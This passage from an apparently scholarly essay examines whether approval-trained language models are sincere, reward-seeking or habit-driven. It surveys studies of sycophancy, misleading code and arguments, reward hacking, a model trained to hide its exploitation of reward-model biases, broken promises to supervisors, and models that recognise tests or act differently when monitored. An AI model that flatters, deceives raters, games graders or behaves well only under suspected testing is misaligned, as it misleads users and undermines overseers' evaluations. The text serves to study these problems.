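Although the rater cares about truth five times as much as about pleasantness, her scores still train the model to say something false. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

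To fix this, they propose working out what the rater believed she was seeing and treating her score as a judgement of that. Her approval of the misplaced hand would then count as approval of grasping. This means interpreting the rater too, because her scores depend on both her beliefs and her values. Lang and Forré prove that her scores may leave her values ambiguous even if we know exactly how she forms beliefs. The ambiguity disappears if the situations she judges give her sufficiently varied beliefs.

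### Three explanations of the same outputs

The calculations so far assume that the model has beliefs about proofs and that approval training changes only what it says. Other explanations fit the same outputs. Suppose a model calls nearly every proof correct, including one with an error that its raters missed.

| Explanation | What the model believes about the flawed proof | Why it says "correct" |
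|---|---|---|
| Approval reading | It is probably wrong | It expects approval for saying so |
| Sincere model with biased beliefs | It is correct | It wants to tell the user the truth |
| Bundle of habits | Possibly nothing | Training strengthened replies of this kind |

A sincere model could acquire biased beliefs because training adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some of those adjustments may affect how the model evaluates a proof, before it chooses any words. Similarly, a salesman who earns more by praising a product may come to believe what he says about it. Suppose the model judges 95% of sound proofs and 90% of flawed ones to be correct, and always says what it believes. Its statements are then perfect evidence of its beliefs, and the manifestation principle holds. But if we initially gave a proof a 0.5 chance of being sound, the model's verdict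 that it is correct would raise our credence only to 0.51. The user is no better off than with a flatterer, though a developer would have to correct a different fault.

The habits that training strengthens can be very narrow. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives two examples. A video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A coding model could learn to add a command that skips difficult tests without reasoning about how its work is scored.

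Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, give more surprising evidence for habits. They trained models on mathematics with rewards that had little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answers, and some models still improved. If we inferred a model's goal from its reward, we would conclude that a model rewarded for wrong answers wants to give wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with its improvement. More plausibly, training brought out ways of working that the model had already learned from text.

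The approval reading is the most ambitious of the three because it attributes varied behaviour to one goal. If a model's answers are unstable because it has a stable wish to please, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, its beliefs could stay the same while its statements changed to suit the listener. The instability would then be evidence that the model is lying rather than that it lacks beliefs.

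How well this works depends on what makes the answers change. If a chatbot tells an author that her proof is correct and tells her rival that it has a gap, a wish to please explains both replies. It doesn't explain why a chatbot would change its answer about where Balzac married from Berdychiv to Paris when the user rewords the question. Millière's view that approval training produces shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies, with no real deliberation about norms behind them, explains the second case better. It is also compatible with the first, since agreeing with whoever is speaking could be one of those tendencies. But a wish to please predicts that answers will follow users' interests, and Millière's view doesn't predict this unless it specifies which tendencies training produced.

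### Which motives does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris propose a behavioural selection model to predict what will drive a trained model's behaviour. They describe the trained model's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that influence what it does. One kind of pattern is a motivation, which favours actions the trained model expects to bring about a certain result. They use motivations only to predict what the trained model will do, so an interpretationist could accept all of this.

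For a coding agent whose reward combines test results with a score from a reward model, selection works like this:

1. A pattern influences the program that the agent writes.
2. The program passes some of the tests and receives a score from the reward model.
3. The two results add up to a reward.
4. A high reward strengthens the pattern, which then has more influence on what the agent does after its release.

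We can judge how strongly training favours a motivation by asking whether an agent pursuing it would earn high rewards. An agent that wants only to pass valid tests does quite well, but it could earn more by also passing incorrect tests and writing responses that the reward model scores highly.

A model can earn the highest possible reward with any of three kinds of motivation. Fitness-seekers want the reward itself or something closely tied to being reinforced. A model that seeks raters' approval is a fitness-seeker. Schemers want something they could pursue after release, such as power, and seek high rewards so that they will be released. The third kind is a mix of narrower drives, perhaps to pass tests when writing code and to sound agreeable in conversation. Parts of the mix may be habits with no goal.

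A model whose goal is to inform people loses reward wherever raters prefer a false answer, so training favours it less than a model whose goal is approval. It can avoid this loss if its beliefs change to match the raters' mistakes. The rewards alone would then favour neither model.

Mallen and Shlegeris choose between equally successful motivations by adding considerations that work like prior probabilities. The text that current models first learned from still strongly influences them, and they miss many rewards because they never happened to try the behaviour that would earn them. One general motive may take less of the network to represent than many separate habits, and it is more useful on unfamiliar tasks. But habits take less computation, because the model doesn't have to work out what would score well. Schemers gain prior probability because a great many long-term goals would give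 a model a reason to seek high rewards. These considerations conflict, and nobody knows how to weigh them precisely.

Developers' tests before release also affect which motives survive. For example, developers might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something clearly harmful. A reward-seeking model accepts, revealing a motive that its developers will try to remove, whereas a model that seeks to stay in use has reason to refuse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take similar motives, such as seeking to stay in use, seriously, and that these motives carry different risks. The approval reading therefore covers several hypotheses, which predict different behaviour when the actions that win approval now differ from those that help the model survive in the long term.

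The behavioural selection model leaves out some influences, including a language model's reflection on its own motives. It also works best for a system that understands the consequences of its actions. A language model that misjudges what raters want can score badly even if its motivation would otherwise earn the highest reward.

### The dispute over whether reward becomes a goal

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considered a powerful model trained with human feedback on many difficult tasks at once. She argued that it would probably learn to do whatever earned high scores, including deceiving its raters, because this would score higher than honest behaviour wherever the raters made mistakes.

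The researcher Alex Turner disputed the assumption that a trained system comes to aim at reward. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish at the time, so training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and throwing it away. If the robot later discovers that the button reinforces it, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since it never acted to get the button pressed. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would reinforce a different habit.

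Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for reward must produce a system that wants reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they mostly want things like food and company. If the only red object in a training environment is also the goal, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that predicts how much reward each available action will bring, then searches for the best one, pursues reward by design. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that directly make rewarded actions more likely, without such a search. Reinforcement learning for language models usually works this way, so Gwern's point doesn't by itself show that language models pursue reward.

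Turner later acknowledged another reason his argument is weaker for language models. His robot had no information about the button early in its training, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about reward, raters and AI systems that seek high scores before anyone starts to reward it. From the first rewarded answer, it can therefore reason about what a rater would like to hear, and if the resulting answer scores well, training may strengthen that way of thinking. Turner still thinks it unlikely that ordinary training will produce a model that values the reward signal for its own sake, which he distinguishes from finding unintended ways to complete a task.

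The approval reading doesn't require a model to value the signal for its own sake. Turner could therefore be right about the signal even if a chatbot calls a flawed proof correct to please its raters. He could also be right about the robot but wrong about most chatbots, because much depends on what a model was already thinking when it received the rewards.

### When approval favours sincerity

Raters often reward the truth, and approval training can then make a model's statements better evidence of the facts. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers. If the original model asserts it half the time, and raters who know better give the true answer a reward 3 higher than the false one, then with λ = 1 the trained model gives the true answer 95%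 of the time.

Whether ratings track the truth depends partly on what developers ask raters to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgements to new cases, so developers can overrule any rating they disagree with. They may provide independent evidence about some matter, so it makes sense to choose raters with relevant knowledge. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A mathematician who judges whether a proof is correct provides evidence about the proof. When a random sample of users say which review they prefer, a model trained on their answers learns about their tastes instead.

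Even when raters are asked the right question, adding more of them helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine raters judge a proof independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the proof has a subtle error, each rater's chance might be only 40%, and the majority is then right about 27% of the time. A reward model trained on these majority judgements would penalise truthful reviews most consistently for proofs with subtle errors, where users most need a reviewer.

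A second counter-argument is that training strengthens whatever in the network produced a rewarded output, which may include the motive behind it. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning trace that the user needs to know whether her proof works, then checks each step and reports an error. If raters approve, training may strengthen the model's concern for the user along with its habit of checking. Enough rewards of this kind could produce a model that aims to inform users, even though its developers selected outputs by approval alone.

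Studies of how training generalises make this more plausible. Researchers who trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to name birds by their nineteenth-century names found that it also began to express nineteenth-century views about men and women. The training had apparently strengthened the model's picture of the sort of author who would use those names. The model that learned to slip security flaws into code seems to have become malicious in the same way. If narrow training can change a model's character this broadly, rewarding candid, careful answers might make it candid and careful more generally.

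The argument works only if the sincere motive is already present, at least in part, because training can't strengthen a computation that never occurs. It applies equally to other motives. If the model reports the error because it expects careful raters to approve, the same reward strengthens that expectation instead. A stated motive may also be a performance. After training meant to give it a more principled character, GPT-4.1 treated a request for help with cheating on a test as a moral crisis. Rewarding traces like this might teach a model to sound principled. To reinforce sincerity, a developer would first have to identify it, which is the problem the interpreter started with.

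The argument also fails where raters are wrong. If the sincere reviewer reports a subtle error that the raters missed, they mark its review down, and training weakens both its concern for the user and its tendency to give that verdict. Choosing traces that sound sincere fixes this only if something other than the raters' opinion determines which verdicts earn a reward.

### Automatic graders

Developers can replace the raters with software, so that *r* is an automatic grader's score. If they keep the penalty for departing from the original model, the best model has the same form as before, and an interpreter who fits utilities to it will recover the grader's scores. "Approval" then means whatever the grader rewards, which may be something no person approves of.

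A reward model is a grader of this kind. The desire to produce numbered lists, which would be hard to dismiss in a chatbot, could start with a reward model that overrates lists. If it gives a reply with a list 2 extra points, and λ is 1, a model that used lists in half its replies will end up using them in 88%, even if the original raters had no preference for them. A system could also seek out such quirks. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

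Software that checks exact properties is harder to fool than a rater. A proof checker rejects an invalid step however well the argument reads. If developers reward only proofs that the checker accepts, they remove the incentive to call a flawed formal proof correct. But the checker doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the user meant. A model might get a proof accepted by formalising an easier theorem without saying so, and its claim to have proved the user's theorem would then be no better supported than an unchecked one.

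*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with loopholes. These let a model, for example, score well on a proxy for the real goal, tamper with the reward, or take advantage of evaluating its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows how easily training selects for such behaviour, but a model could exploit a loophole either out of habit or because it wants reward.

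*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a more direct test, which changes what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by using a tool it had explicitly promised a supervisor not to use.

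| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Later in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The two copies also learned opposite things about the leadership, so a model that put the leadership's wishes first should have broken its promise more often in the last column. The later version broke it far less often there. A fixed habit of finishing tasks wouldn't explain this difference, since the copies had the same task and differed only in what they had read. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training, which supports Cotra's view more than Turner's. These versions had been trained for capabilities with reinforcement learning but had no safety training, so the figures aren't measurements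 of the o3 that OpenAI released.

The test also doesn't show why the model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Either motive would explain the 9%. An observer who saw only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would see it keep its promise nine times out of ten, and might well conclude that it cared about keeping promises.

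## Experiments on models trained for approval

Few experiments change what a model believes about its grader. Most compare a model's answers before and after approval training, or with and without a hint of what the user would like to hear. These comparisons can measure how far a model's statements depart from the truth, but we also need evidence of what the model believed to tell whether it knew those statements were false.

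### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including early versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user said she liked it, and less when she said she didn't. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

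A user's doubt is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so a sincere assistant with little confidence might reasonably back down. But the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong answer even when they had rated their confidence as high when asked separately. An apology that follows 98% of challenges can hardly depend on the question. It may be a habit, or the model may expect approval for backing down.

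Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poets. They then asked for an analysis of each poem but named the wrong poet, for example attributing a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it. Training hadn't given them a false belief about who wrote the poems, since they had named the right poet when nobody suggested another. They may have expected approval for going along with the user, or they may have had a habit of accepting whatever a user takes for granted.

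Sycophancy need not come from raters. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy, giving biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes, increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training on text and example conversations probably contributed too.

### Correct or only convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval improves answers or only makes them look better. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model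 for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests in a benchmark, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

For each task, paid evaluators then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

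| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

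Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models gave more correct answers than the approval-trained models, and their wrong answers misled people much less. The flawed reward therefore caused most of the harm, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming model could have behaved this way without expecting anything of its evaluators. Training rewarded programs that handled simple cases, and a habit of writing such programs would also get past people who test simple cases. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the faulty programs with a small classifier applied to the network's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, though the method had worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The approval-trained model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the classifier may have measured the wrong signal.

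The reading results have a more serious problem. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with the general reward model. The post reports that the original code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so in 86–88% of cases the model didn't receive enough of the passage to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

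The replicators then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the text.

Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is part of realistic evaluation. Many raters do have limited information, but that doesn't explain why the model that writes the answers should be unable to read the passage.

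A model that has seen only a tenth of a story usually has no basis for a belief about the answer, so its invented evidence looks more like confabulation than lying. The model may still be seeking approval by arguing for whichever answer it can defend most appealingly, without having an opinion about which is right. But a habit of writing confident arguments explains the results equally well.

The replicators didn't repeat the human evaluations and ran only small checks on the programming task. They found that the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems. The model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have contributed to the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

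### Claims and measured beliefs

To tell whether a model has a biased belief or disregards its beliefs, researchers have to measure both what it believes and what it claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small Llama models that acted as shopping assistants. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech made without concern for whether it is true.

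A customer asked which of three products had a certain feature. The assistant had a table of product details that the customer couldn't see. Liang and colleagues varied what the table said about the cheapest product, then compared the assistant's claims before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
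|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example with the other model, Llama-2-7b, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant replied that the table didn't specify the screen type of two of the sets. After training, it said that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

To measure belief, Liang and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability of the first token of each answer. They then calculated how closely the claims followed these credences. If *m*₁ is the average credence when the model claims that a statement is true, *m*₀ the average when it claims that it is false, *s* the standard deviation of all the credences, and *q* the share of "true" claims, the correlation is

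*r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

The "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between a model's claims and its credences. Suppose a model says "true" half the time, with an average credence of 0.7 when it does and 0.3 when it doesn't, and the standard deviation of its credences, *s*, is 0.3. Then *r* is 0.67 and the index is 0.33. If training doesn't change its credences but makes it say "true" 80% of the time, and the two averages become 0.525 and 0.4, *r* falls to 0.17 and the index rises to 0.83. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would have an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

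The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. If the multiple-choice answers reveal what the model believes, this is the best evidence so far that biased beliefs don't explain the change. Those answers are also outputs of the trained network, but they changed much less than its sales talk did.

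An approval-seeking model would behave this way, since a quiz has no customer to please, but so would a model that habitually praises products only in conversations with shoppers. Such a habit would have to depend partly on the table, because the trained model claimed the feature less often when the table contradicted the claim than when the table didn't mention the feature. But that doesn't require the model to consider what the customer will approve of.

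Liang and colleagues also report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on scenarios about flawed products. These figures are harder to interpret because every scenario they scored contained negative information. If a model's credences barely differ across scenarios, its claims can't correlate strongly with them, even if the model is honest.

Comparing claims with beliefs also misses paltering, which is making statements that are true but misleading. An assistant might say that a fund has historically brought strong returns without mentioning that it is very risky. Paltering became much more common after training. It also became more harmful, as its estimated effect on how well customers' purchases served them went from −0.49 to −0.89. An interpreter who applied the manifestation principle to such an assistant could be right about every belief it expressed and still not notice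 that it was misleading her.

### When human feedback improves honesty

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) obtained the opposite result in a different kind of task. A model played a guide advising tourists who were picking mushrooms. The guide knew how much each colour and pattern improved or worsened a mushroom's taste, and could tell a tourist about one of them. If spots are worth +1, "Spots are +1" is true and helps a tourist who is choosing between a spotted mushroom and a worse one. "Spots are +2" may help her just as much but is false, while "Red is 0" can be true without helping her.

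Liu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B with versions trained on human feedback. The trained versions were more truthful and more helpful. In a second experiment, the models could only make a given statement or stay silent, and honesty conflicted with helpfulness. The original models favoured helpfulness, while the trained versions balanced the two more evenly.

To estimate what each guide cared about, Liu and colleagues fitted a utility of the form

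*w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × honesty

where honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and helpfulness is the expected value of the mushroom the tourist then picks. When models chose their own statements, human feedback had little consistent effect on *w*, which rose from 0.56 to 0.68 for Llama and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 for Mixtral. Asking the trained versions to reason first had a larger effect, raising *w* to 0.90 and 0.85. Most models told more falsehoods when they reasoned, and far more of those falsehoods were helpful ones.

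So approval training doesn't always weaken the link between what a model has been told and what it says. The shopping and mushroom experiments differ in what benefited the speaker. Liang and colleagues trained their assistants to satisfy customers who couldn't check the claims, whereas a tourist gains nothing from flattery about mushrooms. A guide would usually tell her the truth whether it aimed to inform her or to win her approval, so the improvement isn't evidence for one aim over the other. Some of the improvement may also come from training on example conversations, which makes models better at following instructions of any kind.

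The trained models' honesty wasn't very robust. When Liu and colleagues told the trained version of Mixtral to focus on honesty, it became less truthful. An agent with a stable desire to be honest shouldn't respond like that, so the model's honesty may have been a set of habits instead.

### What raters reward

Whether approval training favours sycophancy depends on how often raters prefer sycophantic replies. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Raters favoured truthful replies, but they also favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the most predictive features. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

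Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to this question with a stricter definition. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification as inappropriate. First, however, they checked whether people prefer more agreeable replies at all, using three sets of comparisons:

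| Dataset and raters | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment: people in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

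Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that models flatter because people like flattery. They also suggest how a model could become sycophantic even if its raters were right every time. If most users in the data make valid claims, agreeing will usually get a high reward, and training may select for a general habit of agreeing.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models directly in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They used factual questions in which the user held a wrong belief, and generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score. They then had a model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning write several replies to each question, and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies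 increased, the selected reply endorsed the mistake more often on the questions where endorsing replies had the higher average score, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Their mathematics implies that training changes a model most where it was originally undecided. Suppose endorsing a mistake earns a reward 1 higher than correcting it, and λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 1. If the original model endorsed the mistake half the time, the trained model will do so 73% of the time. If the original did so 2% of the time, the figure rises only to about 5%. Much of the sycophancy that training adds may therefore concern matters on which the model had no firm belief.

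Raters might reward a false reply because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is most likely to share the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, and published a post-mortem. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. The researchers who replicated the reading experiment also accept that training on users' feedback has led released products to mislead people, but they distinguish this from training on the judgements of hired raters. OpenAI's explanation identifies what the training rewarded, but not whether the updated model expected users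 to approve of its flattery or had simply become more flattering.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 models, from GPT-4o to more recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agree inappropriately. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority human judgement on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

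Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. The test messages were written to provoke sycophancy, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before her message made every model more sycophantic. The average increase was 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The increase therefore came from information about the user, not from the extra text.

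An approval-seeking model would use a profile in this way, because it helps to predict what the user would like to hear. But a profile can also give a sincere model some reason to trust the user, for instance by mentioning relevant experience. A second comparison avoids this problem. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% when she seemed moderately open and 14.0% when she seemed very open. Her openness has no bearing on whether her claim is true, so a model that just believed too many claims should agree equally often in all three cases. Seeking approval would produce this difference, but so would a habit of yielding to people who sound insistent.

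### Likeable answers to personality questions

Models also describe themselves more favourably when they can tell what a questionnaire is for. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) describes a study in which Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha gave models a standard 100-question personality survey. They sometimes cleared the model's memory after every question, sometimes after 20, and sometimes asked all 100 at once.

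After about five questions in one conversation, the models began to present themselves as more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Salecha compares this to talking to someone of average extroversion who suddenly reaches the 90th percentile. When the researchers told the models at the start that the questions were a personality assessment, the shift appeared immediately.

Rewording the questions didn't reduce the bias, so the models weren't just repeating answers to phrases they had memorised. Randomising the question order didn't reduce it either. Reversing the scales, so that a high score was undesirable, reduced it only a little, which suggests that a preference for high numbers wasn't the main cause.

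The article's title suggests the approval reading, and the effect of announcing an assessment fits it well. But people also flatter themselves in personality surveys, and models learn from text that people write, so a model might answer as a typical respondent would without wanting anyone to like it. Eichstaedt suspects that both the text and human feedback contributed, and points out that nobody had rewarded the models for particular survey answers. It would help to give the same models the survey before approval training, because if their answers shifted just as much, raters' approval couldn't be the cause.

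The bias makes it harder to infer a model's goals from a long series of questions. Each question gives the model a little more evidence about what the researcher is trying to measure, so its later answers may be less informative than its first.

### Training that reduces sycophancy

A better judge can reduce sycophancy without eliminating it. Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each of a set of misconceptions, then used a judge to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the winning reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, and about 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies. The ideal judge still failed on some misconceptions because none of the replies were truthful. Adding a request for truthful replies to the reward model's input also reduced sycophancy, but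 by less than using the ideal judge.

Changing the judge's instructions has had a smaller effect so far. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one set of instructions that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training that rewarded the values, 36.9% after training that rewarded their opposites and 37.9% with neutral instructions. For 20 values picked at random, inappropriate agreement increased for some and decreased for others.

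A lower rate of sycophancy doesn't by itself show that a model's goal has changed. If a new judge rewards corrections, a model whose goal is approval will give more of them. It may go back to flattery when the context suggests that a less careful judge is reading.

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the judge alone and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove which penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible:

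penalty = λ × log(*M*₁ / *M*₀)

Here *r* is the reward, *M*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/λ) over the original model's endorsing replies, and *M*₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If *M*₁ is smaller than *M*₀, no penalty is needed. If every endorsing reply scores 1 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 1. With that penalty, the trained model endorses the mistake as often as the original did, so any sycophancy it learned from text remains.

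Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this exact penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy. Both penalties need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty Shapira and colleagues propose also applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so developers have to know which those are. A model would not be penalised for calling a proof correct if nobody had noticed the error in it.

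## Telling rival motives apart

A model that corrects its users may want to inform them, or it may expect its judges to reward corrections. Both explanations predict the corrections, so we can't learn which is right by counting corrections. Evidence favours one explanation over the other only where they predict different behaviour.

### How much one answer can show

Suppose a user is convinced that her flawed proof is correct and will approve only of a reviewer who agrees. A model that aims to inform would report the flaw with a probability of 0.95, and one that seeks approval would do so with a probability of 0.05. By Bayes' theorem, we should multiply our odds on the informing reading by the likelihood ratio:

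P(answer | informing reading) / P(answer | approval reading)

If the model reports the flaw, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely should now be 95% confident in the informing reading.

This assumes that the approval-seeker thinks the user is judging it. Suppose instead that it recognises the test 90% of the time, and that when it does, it guesses that the researchers will approve of honesty and answers as a model that aims to inform would. It then reports the flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and the same answer raises our credence in the informing reading only from 0.50 to 0.52.

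| Chance that an approval-seeker spots the test | If the model reports the flaw | If it hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 for informing | 19 to 1 for approval |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 for informing | 10 to 1 for approval |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 for informing | 2.8 to 1 for approval |

Bad behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour once a model can recognise tests. If each honest answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, we would need about 30 independent answers to learn as much as we would from one with a ratio of 19. The answers may not be independent, though, because a model that recognises one test by its style will probably recognise others like it.

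*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, recommends severe tests for language models. A severe test, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. A test of whether a model wants to inform is not severe if models that seek approval pass it 86% of the time.

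Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a sincere model might wonder about it too. The suspicion weakens a test only if it changes what the model does. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

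How often a model suspects it is being tested in ordinary use also matters. Suppose an approval-seeker spots 96% of tests and reports flaws in 91% of all tests. If it also mistakes 90% of real conversations for tests, it will report flaws in 86% of all real conversations, so the tests give a fair picture of its conduct. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, it will report flaws in about 10% of them all.

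### Changing the judge, the view and the stakes

A tester can set informing against approval in several ways. These are the predictions for a model that is reviewing a flawed proof and is able to find the flaw:

| Change | Model that wants to inform | Model that wants approval | Model with a habit of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
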